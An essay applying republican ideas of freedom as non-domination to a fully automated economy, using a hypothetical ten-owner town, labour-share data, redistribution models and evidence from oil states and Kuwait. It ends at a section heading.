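# Freedom from domination when AI systems produce everything people depend on

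## What domination is and what it would mean to own nothing in an automated economy

Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party of that name, equates freedom with having no master. Its adherents include Cicero, Machiavelli, the English republicans of the seventeenth century and many of the founders of the United States. In recent decades the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit have led a revival that applies it to present-day institutions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry recounts. The revival's central claim is that one person can make another unfree just by holding unchecked power over them, without doing anything to them. Republicans call being subject to such power domination, and they define freedom as non-domination.

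The standard examples of domination are the slave, the subject of a despot, the wife under traditional marriage law, and the worker whose boss can fire at will. AI could add another. If AI systems and robots come to do all the work that people's lives depend on, the owners of those machines will hold what everyone else needs, and people who own no machines will have no work to offer in exchange. Whether those people could be free depends on what domination is and which kinds of dependence cause it.

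### A power that nobody uses

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) builds the definition of domination from a single choice, which consists of the options open to a person. Another agent interferes in the choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Replacing an option usually means attaching a penalty, so that "speak" becomes "speak and pay a fine". Misrepresentation includes manipulation as well as lying. The agent may be an individual or an organised body such as a company or a state. Whether it could also be an AI system is a separate question.

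An agent who can interfere in a person's choice at will, or more or less at will, dominates that person in that choice, even if the agent never interferes. Pettit gives the case of an employer who can fire someone for speaking out for or against the government, but who happens to let people say what they like at election time. In Pettit's terms, the employee then has latitude but lacks liberty, because the employee speaks with permission that the employer could withdraw.

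The Roman version of the case is the slave of a kindly master who never uses the whip and leaves his slaves alone year after year. If freedom were only the absence of interference, these slaves would be largely free. This is harder to accept in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a slave studies the master's moods, learns to please him, and so suffers less interference every year. On the non-interference view, that slave grows freer by becoming a better flatterer. Republicans say the slave is better off but no freer, since the master can still do everything he could do before.

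Isaiah Berlin, the best-known defender of freedom as non-interference, compared a free choice to a set of open doors. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) accepts the comparison but adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. Even when every door is open, the person walking through depends on the doorkeeper's good mood.

Domination comes in degrees because, for Pettit, it involves an ability to interfere with little or no difficulty or danger. It lessens as interference becomes harder or riskier for whoever would interfere. It also varies with how serious the possible interference is, and with whether the power rests on a chance opportunity, like a burglar's, or on a lasting imbalance, like a husband's under a law that favours husbands.

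Older texts call such power "arbitrary", which is misleading because a master who follows a perfectly predictable routine is still a master. "Unchecked" is clearer, though philosophers disagree about what a check is. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) distinguishes three views of when power is arbitrary: when nothing constrains it, when the people subject to it do not control it, or when nothing forces it to track their interests. The disagreement matters in a case the political theorist Frank Lovett once imagined, where a ruling group agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules favour the rulers but also bind them. On Lovett's view at the time, this reduces domination, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains. On Pettit's later view, the people underneath have gained predictability but no control. Below, "unchecked"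 is used in Pettit's sense, to mean that the people subject to a power have no control over its use.

### Which choices count, and how much protection is enough

Nobody can be safe from interference in every choice. Pettit therefore confines the ideal to the basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society and that everyone can exercise at the same time. His examples include managing one's own affairs, communicating and associating with others, moving house, gaining access to material resources and making contracts. The liberty to seize whatever one likes does not qualify, because two people cannot both seize the same loaf. The list also changes with technology and culture, so what a Roman citizen needed for a free life differs from what people need now. Pettit's list for the present includes the freedom to change occupation and employment, which would be of little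 use where nobody hires.

He proposes a test for how much protection people need. They have enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere with them. The test depends on whether people have such a reason, not on how they feel, so a timid person with solid legal protection passes even while trembling, while a brave slave who stares the master down still fails. Passing doesn't require protection against all interference, or that all protection be legal. Interference with trivial penalties may need no legal barrier, and the prospect of disgrace can sometimes restrain the rich as well as a statute could.

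The eye test permits unequal wealth. Pettit accepts that some people will travel by private plane or yacht while others do not, as long as each has the same secure liberty to travel. He still thinks a good deal of redistribution would be necessary, because severe need puts people at the mercy of others. So he objects to a fortune because of what its owner can do to other people with it. His critic Niko Kolodny would base the objection mainly on inferiority rather than on exposure to another's power.

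### Needing things and needing permission

Skinner's recent book is titled *Liberty as Independence*, but Pettit prefers the old word "independency". He explains in a footnote that republicans care about independence from another's will, whereas "independence" suggests independence from all contingencies, or self-sufficiency.

A farmer who depends on rain and a patient who depends on insulin are not thereby unfree in the republican sense, because rain and insulin have no will and cannot threaten to withhold themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about weather and disease, which dominate people only metaphorically. But if one person controls the only well in a dry valley, or the only supply of insulin, anyone who needs the water or the drug also needs that person's permission to get it, and is therefore unfree in this sense.

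In a fully automated economy, the difference between free and unfree people could be whether they need someone else's consent to go on living as they do. Almost nobody in a modern economy could feed and house themselves alone, and in a fully automated one everyone, including the machines' owners, would rely on machines for practically everything. Dependence on machines therefore can't be what makes some people unfree and others free. People who produce nothing and depend on robots for every meal could still be free if they didn't need anyone's consent to keep living that way.

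### Full automation, and how far it had come by late 2026

Capital is everything productive other than labour: land, buildings, machines, robots, computing hardware and AI software. The labour share is the part of total income that pays for human work, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. Full automation means that machines can do all essential work without human labour. A person who "owns nothing" here owns no capital, though they may well have clothes, furniture and a telephone.

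Growiec (2021) explains in *Automation, Partial and Full* that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work in the remaining steps, because the task cannot be completed without them. Full automation, which includes the last step, removes that bottleneck, and demand for human work falls. Workers may therefore benefit for a long time from the same process that later makes them unnecessary.

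*Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026)*, an essay on where income goes at the end of that process, reports that in every canonical model of automation and growth the labour share falls toward zero once automation has gone far enough. It then tests the most promising way out, which is that people want some things precisely because humans make them. A concert by human performers is the obvious case. Let K stand for goods that machines make and L for goods that need a human, and suppose a consumer's satisfaction is

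u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

In this example, machines can supply up to ten units of satisfaction and humans at most one. Yet if capital (K) grows without limit while labour (L) stays fixed, the labour share rises toward 100 per cent. Eventually, each doubling of machine goods cuts the value of an additional unit by more than half, so total spending on machine goods shrinks relative to spending on concerts.

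The essay nevertheless concludes that human-made goods will probably not hold the labour share up. Other things also stay scarce, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts. Some purchases, such as military equipment, keep their value because rivals buy more. Human performances also take up time that people could spend on machine entertainment, which may be far better. Forethought adds that even if the labour share stayed above zero, it might come from a few top entertainers. Most people would then still be unable to live by selling their work.

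Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, use a model of a competitive economy to show that further automation can have both effects if labour's share starts above a certain level. A republican still has reason to watch the share, since it roughly indicates how much income reaches people through work that somebody needs from them.

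In the United States, human work still earned about half of all income in late 2026. Pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). An official measure, calculated differently, fell to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). That measure had held between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century, as Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) notes. Much of the fall came before today's AI. A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the share mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since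 2010. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far. Employers blamed AI for 121,401 of the 617,189 job cuts they announced in the first ten months of the year, as 方 (2026), in *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均*, reports in Chinese. The same article reports that the richest tenth of American households hold nearly three quarters of the country's wealth and the poorer half hold 2 per cent, so a great many people already own close to nothing and have little but their work to sell.

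### A town with ten owners

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, automation is complete. The town's AI-run firms yield 100 million dollars a year, net of costs. Ten adults own all the firms and receive 10 million dollars each. The other 990 own no capital, and nobody has a use for their labour. Real economies need not end up like this. According to Reuters, Barr thought AI might become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", but feared that the gains would instead flow to the owners of a few winning companies. The town is an extreme version of the outcome he feared.

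Now suppose the ten owners are kind and give each of their 990 neighbours 40,000 dollars a year, with no conditions. The gifts cost 39.6 million dollars a year and leave each owner with 6.04 million. Nobody goes hungry or takes orders. But the 990 are still in the position of the slaves with the kindly master, because the owners could stop the gifts at any time, which gives the 990 reason to keep track of the owners' moods.

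Once people live on a payment, whoever can cancel it can penalise anything they do. A resident who wants to campaign against the owners may have to risk next year's income, which is a different option from campaigning without that risk. A sceptic can object that an owner who stops giving merely keeps what is theirs and interferes with no one. The objection has some merit, since Pettit himself holds that an offer a person can refuse only adds an option and leaves the existing ones intact. But the employer in his other example also only withdraws a benefit, and Pettit counts the power to fire someone for speaking out as a power over speech.

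The objection is stronger if the owners would only ever stop giving for reasons unconnected with what anyone else does. No particular choice would then be penalized, though residents would lose the means to make most choices if the owners stopped. Pettit wants the state to step in here as well. When a new technology makes people's hard-earned skills redundant, for example, he says welfare law should supply the resources they need to exercise their basic liberties, partly so that others cannot exploit their plight to extract contracts that would leave them dominated. He adds that this kind of remedy does not depend on anyone having acted wrongly. Even if the ten owners have done nothing wrong, the residents can complain against the state for not changing an arrangement it could have changed.

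### Three places where a remedy can act

Republican theorists try to reduce a master's power rather than improve his character, so they need to know what that power consists of. Lovett (2009), in *Domination and Distributive Justice*, defines domination roughly as arbitrary power that some persons or groups wield over others who depend on them. The fuller account in his 2010 book yields three conditions, each of which a remedy can target: dependency, unequal power, and the lack of any effective constraint on how the stronger party uses that power.

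Dependency is how much a person would lose by leaving the relationship. Cotton, in *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, gives the example of an independently wealthy employee. The boss may be moody and need frequent placating, but the employee can quit without losing much, so the boss does not dominate them. The town's 990 are far more dependent, because they have no other employer to go to and moving away helps only if some other town will support them. A remedy reduces dependency when it gives people an income or assets that stay theirs whatever the owners decide.

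Power in the town is about as unequal as it could be. The owners can cut off the residents, and the residents cannot strike because they have no work to withdraw. Spreading ownership of the firms, or votes in them, could make power more equal. But Lovett has since dropped unequal power from his definition of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the change to Andreas Schmidt's example of two perfectly matched gunslingers, each at the other's mercy because either can kill the other by drawing first. If that counts as domination, balancing power between owners and residents would not be enough, since two sides that can ruin each other are both unfree. Callum Zavos MacRae denies that it counts, because he thinks the complaint against slavers and tyrants was always about unequal status. Even if he is right, people would live uneasily in a town held together by mutual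 threat.

Constraint comes from rules and the people who enforce them. A law could require the owners to pay and forbid them to attach conditions. Cotton points out that the republican ideal gives no guidance on which of the three conditions to attack. A government can free workers from an overbearing boss by giving everyone enough money to quit, or by outlawing contracts that give bosses such power. Either would count as freeing them under Lovett's definition. Cotton concludes that choosing between these approaches requires some further value, probably equality.

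Cotton also finds a gap in Lovett's definition of domination, which full automation would widen. Lovett says that domination can occur only inside a social relationship, where what is best for one party depends on what the other does. Cotton imagines a factory that dumps waste on a poor farmer's land. The farmer cannot pay, threaten or shame the factory into stopping, so the factory's best course is the same whatever the farmer does. By Lovett's definition, the two have no social relationship, so the factory does not dominate the farmer, however bad the farmer's position. Owners who need nothing from anybody would have much the same relation to their neighbours. The definition is flawed because it implies that powerless people escape domination when they become irrelevant to the powerful. Pettit's version avoids this problem because it requires only that one party have the power to interfere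 in the other's basic liberties and know it.

### Private masters and the state

The ten owners are private parties. Republicans call domination by private parties *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*, and remedies for one can worsen the other.

With private owners, it can be hard to say who the master is. If the ten act separately, a resident refused by one can turn to the other nine. Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents dominate, but they include loose groups whose members are ready to back one another. In Pettit's example, the hostile racists who fill a café have made no agreement, but they dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would join in if he told the newcomer to leave. Owners who would respect one another's blacklists would dominate the town in the same way. The nineteenth-century American writers whom Alex Gourevitch calls labour republicans went further.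 They thought a worker who could choose among many employers was still unfree, because the few owned the land and tools and the worker had to accept some boss or other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply, that such a structure makes domination possible and particular agents then do the dominating. The dispute may seem academic to someone in the town, since either way ten people own everything that the other 990 live on, and competition among the ten gives much less protection when none of them wants anything the 990 can offer.

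Suppose the town council taxes the firms' profits at 40 per cent and shares the 40 million dollars equally, so that each adult receives 40,000 dollars a year. The council now decides, instead of the owners, whether their neighbours eat, and it could use the same power to pay them nothing. Joseph Priestley made a similar argument about the American colonies. He described them as living in servitude, though they were lightly governed, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, a power that could compel them to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last.

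Pettit argues that a state may dominate its citizens if it can stop them from leaving, single some of them out, or set the general laws however it pleases. In the town, officials could use these powers to ban leaving, stop one critic's payment, or cut everyone's. His safeguards are, respectively, a constitutional right to leave, general rules under independent courts, and elections together with the freedom to contest what officials do. They suffice when people who lose a public decision have good reason to put it down to tough luck rather than officials' ill will. So a lower payment could be compatible with freedom if the council set it under rules that the residents share in controlling, but residents would not be free if officials could cancel a single troublemaker's payment.

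The town could also skip the tax and divide 40 per cent of the shares equally among its 1,000 adults. If the firms pay out all their profit, each adult again receives 40,000 dollars, and each of the ten original owners ends up with 6.04 million. Incomes are the same as under the tax or the gifts, but different people can stop the payments. The owners can stop the gifts whenever they like, while only the council can stop the payments funded by the tax. When the shares are divided, the council no longer handles the money, but the ten original owners still hold just over 60 per cent of the stock. If each share carries one vote, they can vote at the next annual meeting to keep the profit in the firms.

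## What people lose when nobody needs their work

The idea that people without property cannot be free is far older than any machine that could replace them. "The man that cannot live upon his own must be a servant," the English republican James Harrington wrote in the seventeenth century in *A System of Politics* (ed. Pocock, 1992), but whoever can live upon his own "may be a freeman". The word "may" is important because property makes freedom possible without ensuring it. Harrington notes that a man with enough of his own might still go into service to save it and live at someone else's expense. He applied the same test to whole peoples, arguing that a people that cannot live upon its own gets a monarchy or an aristocracy, while one that can may have a democracy.

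Harrington argues in *Oceana* (1656) that wealth holds people "by the teeth", because anyone who lacks bread is the servant of whoever will feed him, and a man who feeds a whole people rules them. The ten owners of the hypothetical town are in this position.

Harrington was thinking of property in land. Oceana, his book about England under another name, discusses an old royal policy of keeping farms large enough for their owners to live decently and do their own ploughing. Francis Bacon had admired the policy because such farmers made better soldiers than French peasants, which let England hold its own against France, a bigger country. Harrington thought Bacon had partly noticed a more general principle, that power depends on who holds the property. Such a farm protected its owner because it let him feed his household without anyone's permission and made him someone the king needed in wartime.

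Few people ever had that protection. Economic autonomy was far beyond the reach of most eighteenth-century Britons, according to *The Social Conditions of Freedom*. Half a million slaves worked in the mainland American colonies on the eve of independence, and free women had no legal claim even to their own labour, though the colonists boasted that they had no rank above freeman. By Harrington's test, most people in most places have been servants. If wage earners today are any freer, it is largely because somebody needs their work.

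### What being needed has done for people without property

A worker who can leave for another employer has less to fear from her current one. Suppose she earns 3,000 dollars a month and could find an equally good job within a month. Losing her job would cost her about 3,000 dollars, so her boss can't threaten her with a much larger loss. If no one else is hiring, it would cost her all her future pay. Competition for workers can also improve their treatment even when no one makes a threat. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the example of Silicon Valley firms that have offered programmers stock options, free meals and a laundry service. The laundry service probably makes the firm little money directly, but it might keep a programmer from joining a competitor.

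Workers who cannot quit individually can sometimes strike together. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists strikes, boycotts and refusals to work in harmful industries among the ways people deliberately steer an economy. A strike fails if the employer can run the business on AI, and a boycott needs customers with money to withhold. The last workers whom machines cannot replace may lose their bargaining power suddenly. They may have more of it than workers have ever had until machines can do their tasks too, though everyone replaced earlier will already have lost theirs.

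The power to strike could also pass from workers to companies. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that companies controlling advanced AI could disrupt a country as a national strike does, by denying it access to systems it relies on. A legal right to switch machines off might give ordinary people a comparable power.

Land is different, because automation does not stop a field from growing food. A family with its own land, water and tools could go on feeding itself however capable the machines became. A cobbler who owns his workshop is less secure, because he lives by selling his work, and the workshop is of little use to him once his customers buy from machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run businesses to compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, which could make necessities unaffordable in an economy that looks rich. A family that owns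 its farm outright wouldn't have to pay the higher land prices, but it might have to sell if the state taxed the land at its market value.

States have also needed people, as Harrington's king needed his farmers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive largely because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A government has reason to build schools when its economy needs skilled workers, and to extend political rights when it wants a motivated army. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government, so even a dictator has to avoid harming too many of the people he recruits them from. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken these checks and make revolt, the last resort of people with no other power, much harder.

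The loss of tax revenue is easier to put in numbers. Taxes on labour are governments' largest source of income, and Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, take from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood a formula for the most a state can raise from them as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

The most a state can raise by taxing labour depends on labour's share of income and on how far taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If the elasticity that reflects this response is 1 and labour earns 60 per cent of income, the state can raise at most 37.5 per cent of GDP from it. If labour earns 10 per cent, the maximum is about 9 per cent, and if labour earns nothing, the tax raises nothing. The government then has to get its revenue from the owners of capital, which gives it a new reason to care what they want.

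People can be needed and still not be free. Plantation owners needed their slaves and dominated them completely. Being needed protects people only when they can withhold what others need from them, which is why law has mattered so much to wage earners: it lets them quit, form unions and vote. Full automation would leave those rights in place but make the rights to quit and strike nearly worthless.

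### Why physical capital could end up with almost all the income

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a simple model to work out who would receive the income that workers lose. Output Y requires two inputs:

Y = F(K, S), where S = G(H, AI)

K is physical capital, which includes buildings, ordinary machines, computers and robots but, unlike capital in the wider sense, excludes AI software. S is cognitive work, meaning the instructions for the machines, and it comes from people (H), AI, or both. Physical capital and cognitive work are complements, and neither produces anything without the other.

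The authors illustrate this with a standard production function,

Y = (aK^θ + (1 − a)S^θ)^(1/θ), with θ below zero.

The negative θ means neither input can easily make up for a shortage of the other. With equal weights (a = ½) and θ = −1, the function becomes Y = 2KS/(K + S). In a competitive market, physical capital then earns the share S/(K + S) of all income, so the scarcer input earns the larger share. When K and S are equal, physical capital earns half. When there is nine times as much cognitive work as physical capital, it earns 90 per cent, and at 99 times it earns 99 per cent. Increasing cognitive work elevenfold, from nine times to 99 times the amount of physical capital, raises output by only a tenth, since there aren't enough machines to carry out the extra instructions.

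People's share of income depends on whether AI can replace them in every essential task. If AI remains a tool that needs a human user, human thought becomes the scarce part of cognitive work as AI grows more plentiful, and people keep earning a substantial share of income. Much the same happens if AI automates only some tasks, because the remaining human tasks are still a bottleneck. But if AI can replace people in every essential task, firms can add cognitive work by copying software instead of hiring. The fraction of cognitive work that people do then tends to zero, and so does labour's share of income.

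Growiec and colleagues conclude that the share of AI software also tends to zero, and that of physical capital to one. They reason that software is cheap to copy, so computers and robots become the bottleneck. This requires cognitive work to grow faster than physical capital, which is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. In the worked example, equal growth would keep physical capital's share, S/(K + S), constant and below one, and the owners of AI software would keep the rest. Workers lose out either way, but the difference affects which taxes would work.

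Inequality rises because ownership is far more concentrated than the ability to work. Each person has only one brain, as the paper points out, but can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 that one person has everything, the paper puts US income before redistribution at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and ownership of publicly traded shares above 0.9. As income shifts from labour to capital, its distribution comes to resemble that of ownership.

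### Which policies still reduce inequality in the model

Growiec and colleagues compare the long-run effects of policies under full automation. They assume that governments pay out the revenue from each tax or permit sale as a universal basic income (UBI).

| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal capital endowment | Falls | Falls |
| Tax on physical capital | Unchanged | Falls |
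| Sale of permits to build computers and robots | Unchanged | Falls |
| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Falls, less reliably |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Falls, but by less |
| Tax on AI software | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The hypothetical town shows why the top two rows differ. The 40 per cent tax and the equal division of 40 per cent of the shares both narrow the income gap between an owner and a neighbour from 10 million dollars a year to 6 million. Inequality, measured by variance, falls to 36 per cent of its earlier level in both cases, because variance is proportional to the square of the gap. But only dividing the shares changes who owns the firms. Even a 100 per cent tax, which would equalise incomes, would leave the ten as legal owners of everything.

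The paper predicts, speculatively, that heavy taxes on capital would give those owners more reason to hide it or move it abroad, and that they would lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than profits. A basic income therefore needs a rule that ties it to capital income, or it will gradually become irrelevant as the economy grows. An endowment grows automatically with the capital stock, provided that people cannot sell their holdings or accumulate other people's.

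The bottom row of the table contradicts a popular proposal for a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models that governments would collect at the point of sale. Irwin and colleagues favour this tax, but they argue for it only while people are still the main consumers. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Growiec and colleagues agree that a token tax could reduce inequality in the short run, perhaps even more than a tax on physical capital would. They think it stops working later because software's share of income disappears. If hardware and software instead grew at the same rate, software would keep a share of income that governments could tax.

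The model omits a good deal, much of it on purpose. The paper doesn't specify market power or people's preferences, so its analysis doesn't cover an AI monopoly that keeps software expensive. Land and energy are not in the equations, so the entry for taxing them is an extrapolation. The model doesn't treat manual work separately, although Growiec and colleagues note that a shortage of robots might benefit manual workers for a while. Their measure of inequality can also mislead. If foreigners own a country's machines, inequality among residents may fall simply because the profits go abroad and everyone at home has less.

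A government could set the tax rate in the equations at 40 per cent or at 4, and the model includes no reason for it to choose the higher rate or keep it there. Whether it did so would depend on what governments and owners wanted once they no longer needed anybody's work.

### Would rulers and owners neglect people they do not need?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people tolerably well mainly because institutions could not run without them. People influence institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. Once AI replaces human work, a government or company can grow without making anyone's life better.

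Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people either because those people bring in taxes or profits or because they can affect who stays in power. If most revenue comes from AI, a government no longer gets a return on schools, roads or a safety net. Parents may still want human teachers, but that won't keep teachers employed if no one who controls the money has a reason to fund schools. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people poorly.

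According to Carvalho, the industrial revolution caused so much upheaval that advanced economies built welfare states to stave off the threat of socialist revolution. Owners had to make concessions because they needed workers and feared them. With capable AI and humanoid robots, owners would need neither workers nor human soldiers, so they would have no incentive to support a universal basic income and some incentive to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

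Having no selfish reason to help people does not necessarily lead to neglecting them, so the argument is incomplete. Many people spend money on others who are no use to them, and automation could make such spending very cheap. In the hypothetical town, the gifts take about 40 per cent of the owners' income, but if the firms' profits grew a hundredfold, they would take about 0.4 per cent, and owners would have little financial reason to stop them.

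The best reply to this is that competition could discourage governments from supporting everyone. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind countries that did not, and Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and governments that keep people in charge to face the same pressure. A ruler who would gladly pay for everyone might still decide to spend the money on another data centre for national defence. It is hard to say how strong this pressure would be, since it depends on how closely matched the rivals are and whether they can agree to limit the contest. It would be weak in a world with one dominant power, though such a world would have other drawbacks.

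The timing is uncertain too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment*, among other works, for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. People who saw their livelihoods going might resist long before they became powerless, while governments still needed their taxes and obedience. *Gradual Disempowerment* anticipates this objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, weakening resistance as it formed.

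For republicans, all this affects how urgent the problem is more than whether it exists, because owners who stayed generous would still dominate the people who depend on them.

### What happened in states that live off oil

Oil offers a partial test of the incentive argument because it can give a government a large income with little work from its citizens. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it lives largely on payments from abroad that go straight to the government and that few people help to produce.

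*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) was one of the first careful statistical tests of whether oil makes governments less democratic. Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and scored each from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. He measured oil reliance as the value of a country's fuel exports as a share of GDP. He then tested whether greater reliance predicted a lower score five years later, after allowing for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the country's earlier score and the year.

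It did, and countries as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait were in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points because of it. The damage was greatest in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oilfield exporting 10 billion dollars' worth a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income were 800 dollars a year, but by only 0.16 if it were 8,000. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect to oil, but exports of food and other farm products did not. That fits the incentive argument, since farming employs many more people for the same value of exports.

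Ross also tested possible explanations for oil's effect on democracy. Governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes tended to be more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent, so less dependence on taxpayers may explain a modest part of it. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have significantly more soldiers. Higher government spending went with less democracy, as one would expect if rulers use benefits to keep people quiet. This last pattern fits poorly with the prediction that rulers will neglect people they don't depend on, because it suggests that rulers with easy money may pay their people well and answer to them less.

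Ross reports a weakness of his result in a footnote. The result comes largely from comparing different countries, and oil states may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times, a method economists call fixed effects. When Ross tried it, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo designed their study *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) to address this problem. They collected data going back to the nineteenth century so that they could observe many countries both before and after resource wealth arrived. They tested whether a country became less democratic as it relied more on resources, and compared its political changes with those of countries in the same region that had no such wealth. They found no tendency for resources to make countries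 more authoritarian, and in many of their tests resource wealth was associated with more democracy.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s, so oil money could hardly have freed rulers from depending on their citizens before then. When Andersen and Ross looked separately at the later period, they found that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely. This is a reasonable explanation for the conflicting results, but it leaves a much narrower claim than the one behind the intelligence curse. Oil seems to help existing autocrats stay in power, but there is little sign that it destroys established democracies.

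Living standards vary even more than political systems. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource income of a little over 8,000 dollars per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. Irwin and colleagues list Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is very hard to reconcile with these figures.

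Eibl and Hertog explain the contrast by arguing that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt and tend to keep the money when they don't. This is little reassurance about full automation. Drago and Laine point out that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could remove the threat of revolt, and that a ruler who has bought off the population can always go back to repression. They consider Norway a better model because it was a stable democracy with honest courts and a capable civil service before it found oil.

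Oil states are also an imperfect preview because they still need people to drill the wells, run the ministries and guard the palace, even if many of those workers are foreigners. Full automation could remove that need, so the record of oil states may understate the danger. On the other hand, AI could spread to many countries that already have strong elections and courts, and the record of oil wealth in such countries is fairly encouraging.

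### Losing a livelihood by decree in Kuwait

Kuwait shows how much a rich state can take away from people it has treated well. Kuwaiti citizens have long received free health care, subsidies and good prospects of a government job, and oil pays for nearly all of it. These benefits depend on citizenship, which the government began to withdraw on a large scale in 2024. That May, the emir, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution, so there was no legislature to object.

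By May 2025, the news agency Agence France-Presse had counted more than 37,000 people who had lost their Kuwaiti nationality since the previous August, at least 26,000 of them women. Many of the women had become Kuwaiti by marrying a Kuwaiti man, often decades earlier, and had given up another nationality to do so. Some found out when their bank cards stopped working. Kuwaiti courts cannot review decisions about nationality.

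The government cited reasons including fraud and illegal dual nationality, and some of the cases may well have been fraudulent. Oil didn't necessarily cause the withdrawals, since governments without oil have also stripped people of citizenship. But oil made the loss much larger, because so much of a Kuwaiti's livelihood came from the state.

After protests, the authorities promised that women who had lost the citizenship they gained through marriage would keep their social benefits. The promise will spare many of them hardship. But they now receive as a favour what they used to receive as citizens, which puts them in much the same position as the slaves with the kindly master.

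### Pensioners and other people who do not work

Democracies already support large numbers of people whose work nobody needs. OECD countries spend on average about 8 per cent of GDP on public pensions (Italy spends roughly twice that) and about another 2 per cent on people who cannot work because of illness or disability. These budgets have proved very hard to cut, though they would be among the first budgets cut if governments looked after only those who brought in revenue. In 2025 the British government restored a winter fuel payment to most pensioners a year after taking it away, and it gave up a plan to tighten a disability benefit when its own MPs rebelled.

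Pensioners cannot strike or quit, and few of them could serve in an army. Their votes protect their pensions, and so does a widespread belief that they are entitled to them. This is strong evidence against the crudest version of the incentive argument, which holds that people are provided for only while their work or military service is needed.

But pensioners live among workers, and that helps them. Most of them once worked and paid contributions, so they can say they earned their pensions. The workers who now pay expect to grow old themselves, and any of them could have an accident. Many also have parents whom they would otherwise have to support. A worker who votes for decent pensions and disability benefits is partly voting to insure herself. The town's ten owners would have no such motive, because they do not expect ever to be without capital.

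Disability benefits are the better comparison, since some recipients have never been able to work. These benefits show that voters will support people who have contributed nothing in taxes. But such people are a small minority, and supporting them costs each taxpayer little. In the automated town, 99 per cent of residents would need support, and the other 1 per cent would have to pay for it.

That imbalance would also let the 990 residents outvote the owners 99 to one, whereas today's pensioners have to win over voters of working age. People who don't work would therefore have more formal political power in a fully automated democracy than they have now.

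Whether they could use that strength depends on who carries out the council's decisions. When a government today loses an election or a court case, it usually gives way, partly because officials, police officers and soldiers would refuse to help it resist. If machines did those jobs and obeyed the ten owners, the residents could win every vote and still receive nothing. Pensions show that votes can protect people who don't work when other people still do. No country has tested whether votes are enough when a government can enforce its decisions without human help.

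This gives people a reason to act while others still need their work. Irwin and colleagues want taxes on AI in place before governments lose their incentive to pass them. The same reasoning applies to any protection workers might now bargain for, although a law they win by threatening to strike will have to survive after that threat is gone.

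## Whether law alone can free people who depend on others for everything

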